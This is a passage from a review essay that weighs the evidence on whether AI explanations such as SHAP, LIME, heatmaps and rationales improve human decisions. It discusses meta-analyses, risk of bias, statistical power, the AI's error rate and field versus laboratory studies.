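| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Noticed at least one mistake | 13 of 37 people | 24 of 43 people |
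| Mistakes successfully corrected, among those who noticed any | 36% | 60% |

People rated the labelled steps as significantly easier to use and more useful than the ordinary text, but performed worse with them on all three measures. The differences in judging and correcting solutions were not statistically significant, and a simple test on the number of people who noticed a mistake also falls just short of significance. The labelled steps may have made mistakes harder to find, but the sample is too small to be sure.

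The labelled version was about three times as long, which is probably a drawback. The extra length came partly from hidden markup and partly from each step repeating information that ordinary text leaves out. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, readers have more to check, although the clearer steps make each check easier.

Sun works on the content of explanations instead of their layout, developing methods for writing rationales that more faithfully reflect how the model reached its prediction. This could remove one source of error, but when the model's reasoning is flawed, a faithful rationale helps only readers who can recognise the flaw.

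### Having a language model explain the charts

People without AI expertise often cannot read feature attributions correctly. A language model could help by describing the chart in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people and seven charts, including SHAP and LIME attributions and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol explaining what the model behind the chart was for, how to read the chart, and what it showed in this case.

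With the text, people's average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest among people who said they rarely used explanation tools, which is consistent with the expertise reversal effect.

The study measured only perceived understanding. Participants did not have to predict the model's output, find an error or say what a number in the chart meant. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and they leave objective tests to future work. They also found that participants whose perceived understanding rose more tended to gain more trust, but a reassuring text could raise both ratings without improving actual understanding.

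Some of the texts were reassuring for reasons unrelated to reading the chart. The researchers had told the language model to present the charts as support for decisions and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Even someone who did not know what the colours meant would then have a good reason to trust the heatmap.

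Although the text had six parts, people also spent only about 5% longer on the pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them about as much time on the chart as it took to read, or many of them barely read it.

A better test would ask participants questions with definite answers, after a chart alone and after a chart with the text. For example, it could ask whether removing a balcony with a SHAP value of +15,000 must lower the model's estimate by that amount. The researchers would also need to check the language model's own answers, because fluent text that repeats common misreadings could make people more confident in them.

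## What systematic reviews find and how far the studies can be trusted

Single experiments on AI explanations are often too small to be conclusive, and their results conflict. Reviewers have tried to learn more by combining them. Some count how many studies found a benefit, while others do a meta-analysis, which averages the effects and gives more weight to more precise studies.

### What an explanation adds to the AI's answer

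Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 68 comparisons between people who saw only an AI's output and people who also saw an explanation. The comparisons involved about 7,700 participants and came from a set of 27 articles. They cover feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, but not rationales or cited sources. The effect in each comparison is

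d = (average score with explanation − average score with AI output only) ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

Adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised people's scores by a pooled 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, this is a gain of about one point, such as from 70% to 71%. People who had both the answer and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people without any help (0.28 to 0.76), so most of the benefit seems to come from the answer.

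Even the small gain is uncertain, because the studies with the weakest methods reported the largest benefits:

| Studies | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient. A study could count as low risk even if the researchers had not published an analysis plan in advance.

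An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), used 14 papers and also found an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The newer result is statistically significant because it includes more data, not because explanations had a larger effect.

When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average was 0.10 and most of the unexplained variation between studies disappeared, so the near-zero average doesn't seem to come mainly from large benefits and large harms cancelling out. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a typical result, in which AI predictions made people more accurate and explanations had no significant further effect.

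One exception is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested heatmaps with people doing tasks from their own jobs. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate with the AI's predictions alone. A worker can look at the spot a heatmap marks on a product and check for a defect, but a tumour grade is much harder to check this way.

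A small effect may also mean that people fail to use the information in an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether reviews were positive. It estimates that better use of the information in the texts could have made people roughly 10% and 15% more accurate, respectively, than they were with the AI's prediction alone. These estimates are upper limits for an ideal reader, and real people may fall well short of them.

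### People and AI together

Two larger meta-analyses instead test whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23, and that explanations made no clear difference. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI in a meta-analysis of 420 papers and found a shortfall of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

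In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This result seems more favorable than Haag's, but it comes from comparing different experiments, which also had different tasks and models. The researchers call the comparison exploratory. They also used AI agents to select the papers and extract the numbers, and personally checked only 30 papers at each stage.

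Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspect that the results are poor partly because participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants this feedback.

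When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). When people had both, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results come from conditions with both. The shortfall of 0.31 doesn't show that explanations did harm, because the comparison isn't with people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

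Still, the idea is plausible, because the players in the lending game never learned which borrowers repaid and so could not discover that they were misreading the LIME bars. But feedback does not guarantee that people will notice their mistakes. The physicians who tested the useless drug saw what happened to every patient and still believed it worked.

### Reviews of bias and thinking

Reviews of cognitive bias have not produced a comparable pooled figure. *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand et al., 2022) narrowed 285 papers to 37 and identified four ways in which biases and explanations interact. Biases affect how people design explanation methods, and they can distort the user studies that evaluate those methods. Explanations can reduce some biases and make others worse. Because the researchers chose papers that reveal a bias, the review can identify possible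 problems but not estimate how common they are.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or even too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to verify the output themselves, which fits the results of the cognitive forcing trials.

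They left out conference papers, which is a serious omission in this field. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, took all 97 of their user studies from leading conferences. The two reviews can share few studies, so their broad agreement is reassuring. Rong and colleagues found that explanations made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on trust.

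The largest of these reviews, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025), started from 26,290 records and kept 229 papers. Its preliminary analysis sorts the papers' outcomes into trust and reliance, performance, mental workload and information processing, and attitudes such as confidence. The review concludes that the evidence is too fragmented to determine whether explanations work in general or which kinds work across settings. An explanation may help with one outcome but not another; for example, counterfactuals might improve performance without increasing trust.

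### Ratings in place of performance

Much of the good news about explanations comes from asking people what they think of them. The review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies and shows how the picture changes with the question. These are the shares of studies that reported a positive effect, among those that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive |
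|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 33% |

Researchers mostly measured usefulness and trust with ratings, and increased trust is good only if it is warranted. Safety is the most important outcome when an AI makes a mistake, but only six studies tested it directly. The two with positive results both used designs meant to make clinicians think harder. In another, clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

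The 68% for diagnostic decisions is probably too high. Ud Din and colleagues count the study of neurosurgeons as an example of a positive effect, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the heatmaps added no significant benefit beyond the AI's prediction. Counting positive studies also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found a lack of validated, standardised measures and proper documentation, so two studies that both report "trust" may have used questionnaires that asked quite different things. Many of the studies also evaluated the system as a whole and neglected the explanation. None had AI experts as users, although AI experts build the models and the explanation methods.

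### Small groups and stand-ins

Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. (These add up to 52, but the review covered 51 studies.) So many were rated high partly because the reviewers counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however well it was conducted. That rule is crude, but the samples were small, with a median of just ten clinicians.

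Groups this small can't detect the effects that explanations seem to have. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two separate groups, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Reliably detecting Haag's pooled effect of 0.09 takes about 1,900 people in each group. With 50 in each group, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, six times as large. A single small study that finds "no significant effect" is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useless, and one that does find a significant effect has probably overestimated it. Studies need fewer people if everyone works both with and without explanations, but then improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of whichever condition came last.

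The review of 229 papers also found that researchers often recruit online crowd workers or students for decisions that professionals would normally make. Even reviews of professionals can have this problem. The medical imaging review counts 861 "clinicians", but about one in seven of them were the 118 participants in its largest study, whom Ud Din and colleagues themselves describe as non-experts.

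It is unclear which way studying crowd workers distorts the results. They may know too little to catch an AI's mistakes, and they have less reason to try. But in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so studies of them could understate how much explanations help professionals. The manufacturing workers gained a lot from heatmaps and the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing, which suggests that having something to check matters more than being a professional.

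### One label for several behaviours

Researchers have used the term "confirmation bias" when people give more weight to an explanation they agree with, rely more on an estimate close to their own, or gain more confidence from agreement than they lose from disagreement. In the study of bird classifications, researchers even used it for people who had no prior belief to confirm.

These behaviours need different explanations, and some can be reasonable. Counting all such studies as evidence of confirmation bias makes the evidence look stronger and more uniform than it is. Automation bias is only slightly better defined. Romeo and Conti treat it as interchangeable with automation complacency, although they note that other researchers separate the two. It would be clearer to report the behaviour itself, such as "switched to the AI's wrong answer", and discuss its cause separately.

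Independent replications would also help, but researchers seldom repeat each other's experiments closely. The first trial of evaluative AI found a benefit and the second did not, but the two differed in too many ways to show whether the first result was due to chance. The original data are often hard to check too. Berger and colleagues found few public datasets, and Haag had to drop eight papers because they did not report the spread of people's scores and their authors never replied to an email.

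### Why the AI's error rate matters

Many experiments use an AI that makes far more mistakes than a good system would. The AI was right on 6 out of 10 questions in the experiments with difficult puzzles and law-school questions, and on half the questions in the test of links to sources. Researchers do this because it reduces the number of cases they need. To see how people react to 100 wrong answers, they need 250 cases if the AI is wrong 40% of the time, but 5,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

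The trouble is that the error rate can decide which explanation wins. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. An explanation then changes people's overall accuracy by

a × (change in accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (change in accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Among the people who checked facts about endangered animals, those who saw rationales accepted about 14 percentage points more of the AI's right answers than those who saw passages from the article, but caught about 41 points fewer of its wrong ones. The AI was right 70% of the time, and the rationale group was slightly less accurate overall. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 60% of the time, accuracy would be 8 points lower with rationales than with passages. The two would be level if the AI was right about 75% of the time, and rationales would be 11 points better if it was right 95% of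 the time.

The deeper problem is that people probably behave differently when errors are rare. Romeo and Conti describe earlier research in which people trusted automation more when it was more accurate, and often stopped evaluating a system's output critically when they thought it was highly reliable. Someone who has just seen 40 correct answers in a row may not look closely at the next one. Readers who catch 81% of errors when errors are common might catch a much smaller share when they are rare. This limits every calculation that applies behaviour measured at one error rate to another, including the one above.

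The mistakes may also be unusual, because researchers sometimes pick the cases, as in the study of handwritten digits. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2022, found that most studies used simple models. More capable systems may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

A very accurate AI also leaves little for human judgment to add. Suppose an AI is right in 98 cases out of 100. A person who catches both mistakes but wrongly rejects three correct answers brings the total down to 97. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield's (2024) review of 44 articles on experts suggests that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone only when both perform at similar, high levels. In an experiment with an AI that is right 60% of the time and equally uncertain participants, the two may perform at similar levels, but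 not high ones.

Evidence on the effects of the AI's error rate is mostly indirect. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of research on heatmaps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little impact. But studies with more accurate AI may also have had easier images or different participants. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy had an influence, because too few studies reported suitable figures or the figures were too similar. The experiment with the sensible and the rule-following language models did compare very different error rates, but its participants predicted the models' answers rather than making their own decisions.

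A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI that is right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, with or without explanations, and draw the AI's mistakes from the same pool in every condition. Sessions would need to be long enough for people to get used to a reliable system. At 95% accuracy, 200 people with 100 cases each would see 1,000 wrong AI answers in total, which would be expensive but feasible.

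### Laboratory, interviews and field

The different kinds of research agree most clearly that people's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations improve decisions. Clinicians say in interviews and surveys that they want explanations, and participants in experiments say they understand more, but decisions barely improve. Laboratory and interview studies also both find that people trust an AI more when it agrees with them, as the Dutch police officers did in an experiment and the Danish psychologists did while thinking aloud.

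The field experiment with job counsellors supports the more worrying laboratory results. Explanations made both the lending game's players and the counsellors, who were assessing real jobseekers, less accurate. In both cases people seem to have reacted to one striking factor and neglected the other factors behind the prediction.

Field and laboratory results differ on how readily professionals follow an AI. In experiments, participants often give up their own answer, even when it is correct. Only one study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues tested an AI with heatmaps in live clinical work, with 45 emergency physicians. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have relied on the patient in front of them and other information, or they may have been too busy to look. Either way, experiments in which the AI's output is the only new information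 may overstate both its harms and its benefits in a hospital. One study can't establish this, and the counsellors' results show that explanations can affect decisions at work.

Interviews and experiments also give different results on seniority. Rahman and colleagues concluded from their interviews that junior staff need more explanation, but in an experiment, years of experience made little difference to how closely intensive-care doctors followed an AI's dose recommendations. Both findings could be true, since a junior doctor may need help to understand an alert and still follow it no more often than a senior one. To test this, researchers would have to give junior and senior doctors the same alerts, some of them false, and record how well each group identified the false ones.
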